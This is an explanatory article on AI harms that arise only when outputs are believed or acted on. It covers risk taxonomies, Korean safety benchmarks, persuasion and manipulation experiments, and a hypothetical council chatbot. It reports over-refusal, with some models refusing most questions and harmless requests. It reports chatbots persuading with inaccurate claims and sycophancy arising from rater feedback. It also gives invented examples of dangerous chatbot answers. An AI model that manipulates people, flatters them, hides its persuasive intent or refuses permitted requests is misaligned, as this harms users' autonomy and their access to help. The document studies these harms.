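# Social and economic harms that depend on how AI outputs are used

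## Why some AI outputs do harm only through the way they are used

Use-dependent harm arises only when a person or an institution believes an AI output, acts on it, or grows attached to the system that produced it. Intrinsic harm comes from exposure to the content itself, such as when a threat frightens the person who reads it. Many of the harms people worry about in everyday chatbot use are use-dependent, including those from bad medical advice, slanted political answers, and lonely users' dependence on artificial companions.

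### Models, ratings and deployers

A language model is a program that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, such as web pages and books. It produces text by repeatedly drawing a word or piece from those probabilities and adding it to the text. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) explains that a likely sentence need not be correct. Two sentences with opposite meanings can look almost identical ("birds can fly", "birds cannot fly"), and the training text includes novels, outdated facts and lies. Models are far more accurate now than they were in 2022, but they still make mistakes, and the mistakes are written as fluently as everything else.

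After this first stage of training, a model can continue text but answers questions poorly. Developers therefore add a second stage, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or rank several answers to the same request, and further training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This makes the model helpful and polite, but it also brings in the raters' own views. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) describes this influence as a feedback loop between society and the system. Raters can reward only what looks right to them, which is one suspected source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

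Most people use AI models only through products. The organisation that puts a model into a product is the deployer, which may be the model's developer or another organisation, such as a hospital or a bank. The deployer writes standing instructions for the model, connects it to records or to tools that can send and order things, adds filters, and decides who sees the answers and how they are displayed. It can also put a warning next to an answer or give the assistant a first name and a warm voice. The deployer can do all of this without changing the model.

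### One sentence in three places

Suppose a model writes that a patient with rheumatoid arthritis should take 10 milligrams of methotrexate every day. Methotrexate for this condition is taken once a week, and taking it daily can be fatal.

The same AI output can be harmless or dangerous depending on how it is used. Suppose an output mistakenly says to take a weekly arthritis tablet every day. A pharmacist who reads it spots the mistake and loses ten seconds, but a patient who reads it at home may follow it. In an automatic refill system, software extracts the dose and orders about thirty tablets for the month instead of four, without anyone reading the output. Accurate outputs can also do harm, since a weekly dose that suits most adults with arthritis may be dangerous for someone whose kidneys are failing.

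Weidinger and colleagues used wrong medical dosages as an example in their 2022 taxonomy, which sorts 21 risks into six areas. Most of the use-dependent harms fall under misinformation or what they called human-computer interaction harms, such as undue confidence in a chatbot that seems human. Much of this subject was still prediction in 2022. They listed overreliance on human-like systems as an "anticipated" risk, meaning that nobody had yet observed it in language models, and they left out risks tied to particular applications, such as chatbots for psychotherapy.

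The other areas help show which harms fall outside this class. Hate speech hurts people when they read it. A model that reveals someone's medical diagnosis has already violated that person's privacy, whatever users do with the information. These harms are intrinsic, but they can lead to further harms that depend on use, as when an employer acts on the leaked diagnosis. A guess about someone's sexual orientation can likewise lead to discrimination if someone believes it, whether or not it is correct.

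Excluding deliberate crime with AI is more awkward, because a scam email also does no harm until the victim pays. Crime is excluded because someone intends to do damage with the output, and the remedies are those for crime, namely restricting access, monitoring use and catching the culprit. The class therefore includes an AI shop assistant that steers customers towards more expensive goods, but not a fake bank clerk. The 2022 taxonomy makes the same division, with accidental misinformation in one area and disinformation campaigns, fraud and malware in another. Weidinger and colleagues conceded that the line is hard to police, because telling the two apart can require knowing what a user intends, and finding that out may invade privacy.

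### From output to loss

Use-dependent harm travels along a chain. An output reaches a reader, or a program standing in for one; the reader forms a belief or an attachment; someone acts on it; someone bears a loss. The person who loses is often not the reader. As rough arithmetic:

**expected harm = number of uses × chance of the output × chance that someone acts on it × size of the loss**

The invented figures below compare three products that use the same model. Each product handles a million dosage questions a year, and in every product the model gets one in 10,000 dangerously wrong. Each mistake that someone acts on costs $20,000.

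| Setting | Wrong answers a year | Share acted on | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference tool for pharmacists | 100 | 1% | $20,000 |
| Health chatbot for patients | 100 | 30% | $600,000 |
| Automatic refills | 100 | 90% | $1,800,000 |

The refill system's expected loss is ninety times that of the pharmacists' tool. Halving the model's error rate would halve every figure in the last column. Adding a pharmacist's check to the refill system would cut its expected loss by almost 99%, if the check worked as well there as it does for the pharmacists' tool.

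The formula helps keep track of the factors, but it is easy to take too literally. The factors are not independent. Weidinger and colleagues pointed out that when a model gets better at some tasks, people may be more likely to believe its misinformation in others. If errors become half as common but readers become twice as likely to act on them, the expected harm is unchanged. The harm due to the AI is also only the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. A patient without a chatbot might have asked a doctor, used a worse website, or asked nobody.

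Scale causes a further problem. Some effects are too small to detect in one conversation and matter only because there are so many conversations. The multiplication accounts for those well enough, but other effects exist only in the aggregate. If millions of people draw on the same few models, their writing and ideas may grow more alike, even though no single user has suffered a loss to enter in the last term.

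### Three layers of evaluation

A developer can measure how likely a system is to produce a bad output without studying its users, but measuring how likely people are to act on that output takes a different kind of test. Weidinger and colleagues built their 2023 framework around this difference, with three layers of evaluation that they illustrate with misinformation. *Capability* evaluation tests the system itself, for example how often it produces false statements. *Human interaction* evaluation studies people using the system, including whether they believe the statements and whether labelling AI-made content helps. *Systemic impact* evaluation studies the surrounding society, economy or environment, for example whether trust in shared media declines. That trust depends partly on things no AI company controls, such as whether a country has institutions that check facts.

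The idea comes from safety engineering. Engineers in industries with hazardous materials used to assess how each component could fail and treat the combined results as an assessment of the whole system. That works badly where people and software interact freely. In the refill example, every part may perform to specification, with the model making one error in 10,000 and the ordering software making none, and patients still get the wrong dose. Different teams can work on all the layers at once, and a result in one layer may give early warning of trouble in another, as when a system turns out to serve some groups of users worse than others.

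Research on how people interact with AI relies heavily on randomised experiments. Researchers randomly assign people to discuss either a tax proposal or gardening with a chatbot, for example, and then compare the two groups' views on the tax. Because the groups were formed by chance, a difference too large to be explained by chance is the effect of the conversation. Results are often given in percentage points or standard deviations. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so support that goes from 40% to 44% has risen by 4 percentage points, or by a tenth of its original level. A standard deviation is the typical spread of answers among the people studied. If answers on a 100-point scale typically lie about 25 points from the average, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is a shift of 5 points. Some effects, such as isolation from overuse, may appear only after repeated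 exposure, so a single session will miss them.

In 2023, few safety evaluations looked beyond a model's capability. The Google DeepMind team behind the framework gathered every safety evaluation of generative AI it knew of up to 10 October that year and found that 85.6% tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023, *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*). The team called this shortfall the "context gap". Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) reported the same gap in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, after reviewing more than 200 evaluations, most of which examined the model but not its surroundings.

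Those shares are out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the count by layer. Experiments on persuasion, trust and attachment appeared in 2025 and 2026, so the middle share may well have grown. Developers' own reporting is less encouraging. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored the detail in 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. The scale ran from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough to understand the result in context). Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. The developers' average for bias fell from 1.4 in the second quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter. The decline was therefore uneven, and some quarters include only a handful of models. One interviewee at a company said that evaluations often run only if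 they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

The survey by Reuel and colleagues scored seven subjects that can be examined without considering a particular product, including bias, privacy and energy use. It left out effects on trust and inequality, reasonably, because testing a finished application requires knowledge of its setting that the model's developer often lacks. Weidinger and Isaac would assign such tests mainly to the companies that build applications and to public authorities, and leave forecasts of wider social effects to outside groups. If neither the model's developer nor the application builder runs these tests, the likelihood that someone will act on a bad answer remains a guess.

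### How experts rate these risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in 37 countries to judge 24 AI risks over the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. To rate severity, each expert spread 100 points over five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

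False or misleading information ranked fifth by severity, with a mean score of 3.44 out of 5 and a 12.8% chance of catastrophe if governments and companies add no new safeguards. The top three risks each scored 3.49, so the order among the highest-ranked risks means very little. Overreliance and unsafe use, which covers misplaced trust, emotional dependence and treating a machine as human, ranked 20th by severity but eighth when the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most. In that vote, 21.6% chose loss of consensus reality, in which people stop sharing the same facts as they receive personalised falsehoods that suit their beliefs.

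The rankings of 20th and eighth differ partly because only people who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity, while everybody voted on top concerns. Saeri and colleagues also suspect that the severity scale missed some of what the experts cared about. The scale supports this, since its ten columns of harm include deaths, money and privacy, but none covers dependence, loneliness or lost skill.

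The high ranking of false information also deserves some suspicion. The study defined that risk as inadvertent, yet one panellist justified a rating by citing scams that cost Australia around $10 billion a year, and another cited governments that stay in power through falsehood. Both are deliberate deception, which the study lists under misuse, so the 3.44 rating probably reflects some deliberate misuse. A third panellist gave a reason for less concern, arguing that the extra harm from AI "has a ceiling" because people already take in so much misinformation from television and similar sources. All these ratings are opinions, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than proven forecasters do.

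The panel judged users and bystanders the most vulnerable, and put the main responsibility on governments and the developers of general-purpose models. Some members dissented, stressing the deployer's role. One wrote that deployers choose the defaults, ranking and guardrails, and collect the gains from engagement. Another argued that a developer of general-purpose models has few technical means of keeping their outputs from polluting public debate, whereas a deployer can, for instance, limit access for vulnerable people. That panellist thought the majority had conflated the two roles because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are both developers and deployers.

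## How neutrality, anthropomorphism and sensitive uses are defined and told apart

Developers and deployers have to define a kind of harmful answer before they can block it or count how often a model gives it. The *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025) from KT, a South Korean telecommunications company that builds its own language models, defines eleven categories in three domains. The content-safety domain covers violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness. The legal and rights-related domain covers privacy, illegal or unethical acts, copyright, and weapons. The socio-economic domain covers political and religious neutrality, anthropomorphism, and sensitive uses.

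KT distinguishes primary risks, which lie in an output itself, from secondary risks, which appear when people use the output. Its socio-economic domain covers secondary risks. *KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) adopts the scheme for a Korean safety test of models that read images as well as text. It describes the domain as harm that depends on how people use an output, such as manipulation or misplaced trust, even when the content is not harmful in itself. This is very close to use-dependent harm. The domain's name is a little misleading because other lists use "socioeconomic" for job losses and inequality, which this domain does not include.

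### What the definitions cover

The neutrality category covers content "promoting or encouraging the infringement on individual beliefs or values" and thereby inciting religious or political conflict, such as an answer that urges people to disrupt the opening of a mosque. Most people would call a model biased if it wrote a detailed, persuasive essay for one party and three weak sentences for its rival. Tests of even-handedness, described later, look for this kind of slant, but KT's much narrower definition excludes it because the responses infringe nobody's beliefs and incite nobody. The definition does cover a model that insults Catholics and Buddhists equally, which a test of balance would miss.

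In this scheme, anthropomorphism means content asserting that AI has emotions, consciousness, human-like rights or physical attributes, beyond what is needed to convey information. Under this exception, a model can explain the philosophical debate about machine consciousness, so the definition mostly covers statements a model makes about itself. It does not cover product design choices such as a first name, a warm voice or typing dots, because they suggest that somebody is there without asserting it. A later section discusses these choices.

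Sensitive uses cover advice in specialised fields that goes beyond basic knowledge of the field and may significantly affect a user's decision. For example, telling a benefits claimant to spend her savings before she applies is advice, while telling her that savings can reduce a benefit is basic knowledge. The advice would still count if it were lawful and wise, because accuracy is not part of the definition. The definition assumes that a user has a decision to make, so it does not fit well with the automatic refill system in the methotrexate example, which orders tablets without anyone reading the output. Legal lists of high-risk uses, by contrast, can cover automated decisions.

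All three definitions describe content, even though the domain is defined by use. The reason is probably practical. KT uses the scheme to run a filter that labels an answer safe or unsafe every 100 characters while the model is still producing it. The filter receives only the text, which can't be used to tell whether the reader is a pharmacist or a patient. KT also built a filter that deployers can make more or less strict for a particular service or age group, but it grades only the four content-safety categories and so doesn't cover this domain, where such adjustment matters most.

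### Four answers from one chatbot

Suppose a city council runs a chatbot that helps residents claim benefits, and in one day it gives these answers to four people:

- "The Harbour Party will raise your housing benefit. Vote for them on Thursday."
- "Welcome back! I missed you."
- "Stop taking your blood-pressure tablets until the medical assessment, so the assessor sees how ill you are."
- "You and I share a faith. Refuse the transfusion, and don't listen to relatives who have turned away from God."

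The party endorsement fits the name of the neutrality category but fits its definition only awkwardly, because it is a request for a vote that doesn't attack anyone's beliefs or stir up conflict. It fits better under the looser definition that Kim and colleagues gave their automated judges, which includes instigating political or religious stances. A council would want to block the endorsement under either definition.

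"I missed you" expresses a feeling, so it counts only as anthropomorphism. Most claimants will ignore it, but someone who speaks to nobody else all week might not. The advice about tablets is a sensitive use because it concerns a medical decision and goes far beyond basic knowledge.

The transfusion answer falls into all three categories. The chatbot claims a faith, which implies a mind that can believe. It uses religion to set the patient against her relatives, and it pushes her towards a medical decision that could kill her. Removing one fault leaves the others. If the developer deletes "You and I share a faith", the answer no longer implies a human-like mind, but the chatbot still sets believers against unbelievers and tells her to refuse treatment. If the developer also deletes the remark about relatives, the dangerous medical advice remains.

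Kim and colleagues argue that sorting risks by how the harm arises eliminates overlap between categories. The transfusion answer is a counterexample, and KT concedes that strict separation is inherently difficult. Overlap hardly affects a filter, which can block an answer as soon as one category applies. But it can lead to an undercount of failures under a single label. For example, the count for neutrality may leave out a religious appeal that an assessor filed under medical advice.

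### How other schemes divide the same ground

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, a database of more than 1,700 risks taken from 74 existing frameworks, has no separate category for anthropomorphism. It puts users' tendency to humanise AI under "overreliance and unsafe use", along with reliance on AI in a medical emergency. Saeri and colleagues' experts also rated this category. The category is based on what happens to the user, so it includes an answer that never mentions feelings if someone comes to depend on it. This makes it a better guide to how people get hurt but less useful for a filter, which cannot observe dependence in a single answer.

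*AssurAI* (Lim, Han and colleagues, 2025), another Korean test set, adopts the overreliance category. Its list of 35 risks has no category for anthropomorphism or specialised advice. The closest to anthropomorphism is "misrepresentation", in which an AI system passes off its output as human work or impersonates a particular person. This does not cover a chatbot that openly calls itself a chatbot but tells a user "I missed you". The team chose risks partly by how easily it could build test data for them, so the omissions do not mean that it thought these risks unimportant.

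Thirty of those 35 risks come from *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (Zeng, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), which extracted 314 risks from a line-by-line reading of eight government policies and 16 company policies. It groups advice in heavily regulated industries with automated decision-making, under operational misuse. One of its sources is an OpenAI policy that prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice "without review by a qualified professional". This rule is entirely about use, because it forbids giving a paragraph directly to a patient but allows the same paragraph once a doctor has checked it, and only the deployer can know whether that check took place.

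A simpler test is to classify text by topic. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing AI applications in Singapore, counts any text about symptoms, treatments or access to healthcare as medical, and any text about the country's political institutions and events as political. Its examples of political text include a request to summarise a session of Parliament. This test is easy to apply and suits a deployer that wants its shop assistant to avoid politics altogether, but a benefits chatbot could answer very few questions under such a rule.

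*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, classes specialised advice as a "contextual" hazard, harmful in some settings and harmless in others, so whoever applies the standard can leave it out where it is irrelevant. When the category applies, financial, medical, legal or electoral advice passes if it comes with a disclaimer, and assessors do not check whether the advice is correct. The benchmark has no category for anthropomorphism or neutrality.

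Risk taxonomies categorize political content differently. Zeng and colleagues list political usage among societal risks, alongside deception and manipulation, and treat religion mainly as a characteristic that discrimination rules protect. Lim and colleagues list political persuasion, undue influence on politics, discouraging people from voting, and sowing division separately. The MIT AI Risk Initiative puts inflammatory political speech under toxic content and propaganda under malicious actors, but neither description fits a council chatbot that accidentally endorses a party.

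Applied literally to the four answers, the published definitions give roughly this result:

| Answer | KT | MIT AI Risk Initiative | Lim and colleagues | Ghosh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for the Harbour Party | Neutrality, on a loose reading | No clear place | Political persuasion | Specialised advice, unless it has a disclaimer |
| I missed you | Anthropomorphism | Overreliance and unsafe use | Overreliance and unsafe use | None |
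| Stop the tablets | Sensitive uses | Overreliance and unsafe use | Overreliance and unsafe use | Specialised advice, unless it has a disclaimer |
| Refuse the transfusion | All three | Overreliance and unsafe use | Overreliance and unsafe use | Specialised advice, unless it has a disclaimer |

### What the Korean test measured

Kim and colleagues tested twelve models, most of them small, on Korean questions paired with images. The general set adapts questions from an English-language benchmark and has 150 items per category. The Korea-specific set draws on Korean social issues and online forums. Two language models judged the answers, and an answer failed if either rated it unsafe. One judge, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, was also one of the twelve models tested, but scoring it with the other judge alone moved its rank by at most two places. The table gives the lowest and highest failure rates among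 the twelve models.

| Category | General set | Korea-specific set |
|---|---|---|
| Political and religious neutrality | 64.0–99.3% | 7.3–41.9% |
| Anthropomorphism | 0–2.7% | 5.9–31.9% |
| Sensitive uses | 18.0–57.3% | 7.4–45.3% |

Much of the contrast in the first column between high failure rates for neutrality and low ones for anthropomorphism comes from the questions. The general neutrality items come from the "political lobbying" part of the English benchmark, which *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) defines by tasks such as producing large volumes of campaign material. A refusal counts as safe, so a failure rate of 99% means roughly that the model agreed to do campaign work 99% of the time. A model that wrote equally good leaflets for every party would fail every time, even though it favoured and incited nobody.

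The sensitive-use items are mostly requests for legal, financial or health advice. Kim and colleagues told their judges to mark an answer unsafe if it contained steps, tools, figures or conditions, whatever the topic, and to give no credit for warnings. This is nearly the reverse of Ghosh and colleagues' MLCommons rule. Under a literal reading, Kim and colleagues' rule marks the correct instruction to take methotrexate once a week as unsafe because it specifies a time, while the MLCommons rule accepts the potentially fatal instruction to take it every day if the model adds that the patient should ask a doctor.

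For anthropomorphism, the English benchmark had too few suitable questions, so the Korean team generated 50 new ones and paired each with three kinds of image. Seven models never failed, and the worst, Google's Gemma with 27 billion parameters, failed four times in 150. Failure rates were higher on the Korea-specific set, but its topics fit the definition only loosely. One concerns a user who falls in love with Iruda, a Korean chatbot, and involves no claim by the chatbot. The judges also looked for any kind of harm and treated the category definitions as background, so a model could fail an anthropomorphism question without claiming any feeling.

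The two columns also can't be read as a before-and-after comparison, because the two sets differ in topics, images and question templates. In the Korea-specific set, ten of every eleven questions have been reworded to get past a model's refusals. That should raise failure rates, but Gemma's rate for neutrality was 41.9% there, against 98.7% on the general set. The most likely explanation is that the Korean questions ask for different things, such as support for Japan's claim to Dokdo, a group of islets that South Korea controls. Because of the differences between the sets, Kim and colleagues warn against attributing the gap to Korean culture.

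In KT's own text-only tests, all four models also gave fewer safe answers to harmful requests in the socio-economic domain than in the content-safety domain. KT's model answered safely 83.1% of the time in the socio-economic domain and 97.7% in the content-safety domain, while Meta's Llama 3.1 did so 63.3% and 79.6% of the time. KT suggests that socio-economic standards are harder to apply because they vary with culture and social values.

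### How far the judges agree

People have to decide what counts as unsafe before a machine can copy them. To check the automated judges, Kim and colleagues had humans assess 300 answers, with extra ones from politically and culturally sensitive categories. Humans and machine agreed on 81.3%. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, since two people who each flip a coin to choose "safe" or "unsafe" will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa removes the luck:

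**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

The team reports a kappa of 0.626, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With raw agreement of 81.3%, this implies chance agreement of about 50%, since (0.813 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.626. That is respectable for a subject like this, but the judges differed from the humans on 56 of the 300 answers. When KT's human assessors rate answers, the company orders another round if a related measure for several raters falls below 0.75.

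Human judgments of harm are also uncertain. Three Korean researchers from outside the project examined 110 test items and agreed 92.7% of the time on whether an item was in the right category, but only 73.9% of the time on whether it was harmful. The rule for combining the judges' verdicts matters even more. Averaged over all models and categories, the failure rate on the general set is 37.9% if one judge's objection is enough to count as a failure, and 19.2% if both must object. The ranking of the models changes less than the rates do, so the test is more useful for comparing models than for stating how often any of them is unsafe.

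### From a failure rate to a harm

Ghosh and colleagues write that their hazard list "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". The same caution applies to the Korean scores. In the formula for expected harm, a failure rate can at best help estimate the chance of a bad output, and only for questions that the test designers chose. It doesn't measure how many residents would follow the council chatbot's advice or what they would lose. For sensitive uses, the failures it counts may not even be bad outputs, since a detailed and correct answer about a benefit claim can fail.

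A model with a low failure rate can also cause losses by refusing to answer. Naver's HyperCLOVA X THINK had the lowest overall failure rate on the Korea-specific set, 10.4%, and refused 51% of the questions. GPT-5 nano had the lowest on the general set, 13.3%, and refused 60.6%. Refusing is often right when questions are meant to provoke bad answers, but Kim and colleagues found that models with high refusal rates also tended to refuse harmless requests on a separate test. Safety scores don't measure the losses that may follow, such as a month's rent for a resident who cannot get an answer about a deadline.

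An overall score would be a poor way for the council to choose a model. GPT-5 nano failed none of the general questions on self-harm, privacy or weapons, but it failed 27.3% of those on sensitive uses. The smaller Ministral-3 model had the lowest failure rate for sensitive uses, 18%, but failed 98.7% of the neutrality questions. Sensitive uses matter every day for a benefits chatbot, and the council would learn more about them by asking its own benefits advisers to check a few hundred answers for accuracy and then watching what claimants do with those answers.

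## How chatbots persuade and when persuasion becomes manipulation

Persuasion is influence on someone's beliefs or actions that the person could, at least in theory, resist. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) divides it into two kinds. Rational persuasion changes someone's mind with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken the person's ability to decide.

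Suppose a bank tells its chatbot to sell five-year fixed-rate mortgages. If the chatbot sets out the rates, the fee for leaving early and what a customer would pay if interest rates fell, it is using rational persuasion, because she can check each point and still say no. If it writes that responsible parents don't gamble with the family home, it is manipulating her by playing on her guilt without giving her any information about the mortgage. Deception is manipulation that creates a false belief, for example that the offer ends tonight when it doesn't. Coercion relies on a threat, such as a warning that the bank will call in her overdraft unless she signs, or on an irresistible incentive. Nudging changes how a choice is presented without removing any options, for example by ticking the five-year box in advance.

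Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) define manipulation as hidden influence, "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power", and argue that it undermines autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies to this line of argument that people can be fully autonomous even when someone manipulates them, so a loss of autonomy has to be shown separately. Hiddenness is also a doubtful test. Robert Noggle points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) that most people count guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure as manipulation, even though these are hard to miss.

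Noggle himself holds that a manipulator induces a faulty state of mind, such as fear out of proportion to the danger. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes this as an account centred on the influencer, who must act intentionally. Such an account is hard to apply to chatbots because it is unclear whether a language model intends anything. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by defining an output as manipulative if it is likely to work in the ways described, whatever anyone intended.

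### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues would say that the chatbot wronged the guilt-tripped customer even if she ended up with an excellent mortgage, and they call this wrong a process harm. An outcome harm is the damage that follows from the changed belief or act, such as a mortgage she can't afford. Manipulation always involves some process harm, though other considerations may outweigh it. Rational persuasion involves none, but it can still lead to an outcome harm. For example, someone might have excellent reasons for giving a child a nutritious meal and not know that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

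Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision, but only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Without the harm requirement, the ban might cover any AI-written advert that appeals to people's vanity.

A developer testing a model before release can't wait for significant harm to occur, and causing it in an experiment would be unethical. But the developer can reliably observe the model's behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures process harm by counting manipulative tactics in a model's replies. It uses small changes in what people believe and do as a stand-in for outcome harm.

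### Why more claims persuade more people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how chatbots change political opinions. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

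The team compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Extra persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the first stage of training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open Llama models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence | 2.3 |
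| Tailoring arguments to the person | 0.4 |

The last figure is surprisingly low, given that much of the worry about AI persuasion concerns messages built from personal data. For the third row, the team trained a second model on past conversations to predict which draft reply would shift opinion most, and used it to pick replies. With this method, a Llama model that can run on a laptop was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so an organisation doesn't need a leading model to persuade people.

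The fourth row suggests that chatbots persuade by supplying information. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to supply information shifted it by 10.6. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. On average, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. A language model can produce a long, relevant reply almost at once and meet each objection with more evidence.

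Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Across the study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the figure was 62% when it was instructed to supply information and 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of claims inaccurate.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the team instructed a Llama model to make things up, its accuracy fell slightly and it became no more persuasive. More likely, a model prompted for more and more evidence runs short of solid facts and uses weaker claims instead.

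### Chatbots against champion debaters

If chatbots persuade through the number of claims they make, they should beat even very skilled people, who can't type as fast. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this prediction in 18,978 conversations. The human opponents included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Other opponents included professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

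| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and find out what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

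The team then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With these limits, the AI did as well as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points either way. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. People's ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, fell about twice as far as their ratings of how well it understood them.

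This is good evidence that speed and length produce the advantage, though the experiment changed both at once and can't separate their effects. Why more claims are more persuasive is less clear. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular reader. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart, but the difference matters ethically. A reader persuaded by an argument that answers her doubts is responding to a reason, whereas if the length of the list persuades her, she is relying on a mental shortcut, and a chatbot that exploits that shortcut may be manipulating her under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition.

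People were also poor judges of accuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match). People's feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones.

Most of the effect had worn off by September 2026, when the team contacted participants again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. One conversation therefore has little lasting effect, and the practical effect depends on how often people have such conversations outside paid surveys. The next section describes an eight-week field experiment under more ordinary conditions.

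### From opinions to actions

A person may agree with a campaign and still do nothing about it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports what 14,779 British adults did after talking to a chatbot about one of several real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. The researchers, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, counted a signature only if the participant submitted a name and email address on a separate page. A persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

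The advantage of giving facts did not extend to getting people to sign the petition. In the first experiment, telling the model to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but signing rose by about the same amount either way. The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

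Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much a strategy changed people's opinions and how much it changed whether they signed a petition. But they compared only eight strategies in one experiment and 15 combinations of model and instruction in the other, so they could easily have missed a modest correlation. A more informative finding is that opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already did. Among those supporters, the chatbot was getting people to act, and a survey of opinions would have missed much of its influence.

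Facts about what an action will achieve can still move people to take it. In one experiment from the contest with human experts, each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate some of it to Save the Children. The AI explained what donations accomplish and raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence. Four and a half months later, neither type of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

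The petition experiments also show how easily ordinary campaigning can become manipulation. The researchers instructed the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, which makes the influence hidden in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's sense. One strategy provoked moral outrage, and another had people imagine how much they would regret doing nothing. Whether such an appeal is manipulative depends on whether the emotion fits the facts, which we can't determine from the number of signatures.

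### Google DeepMind's test for manipulation

Most persuasion experiments measure how much a model sways people but don't record whether it used manipulative tactics. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both in nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

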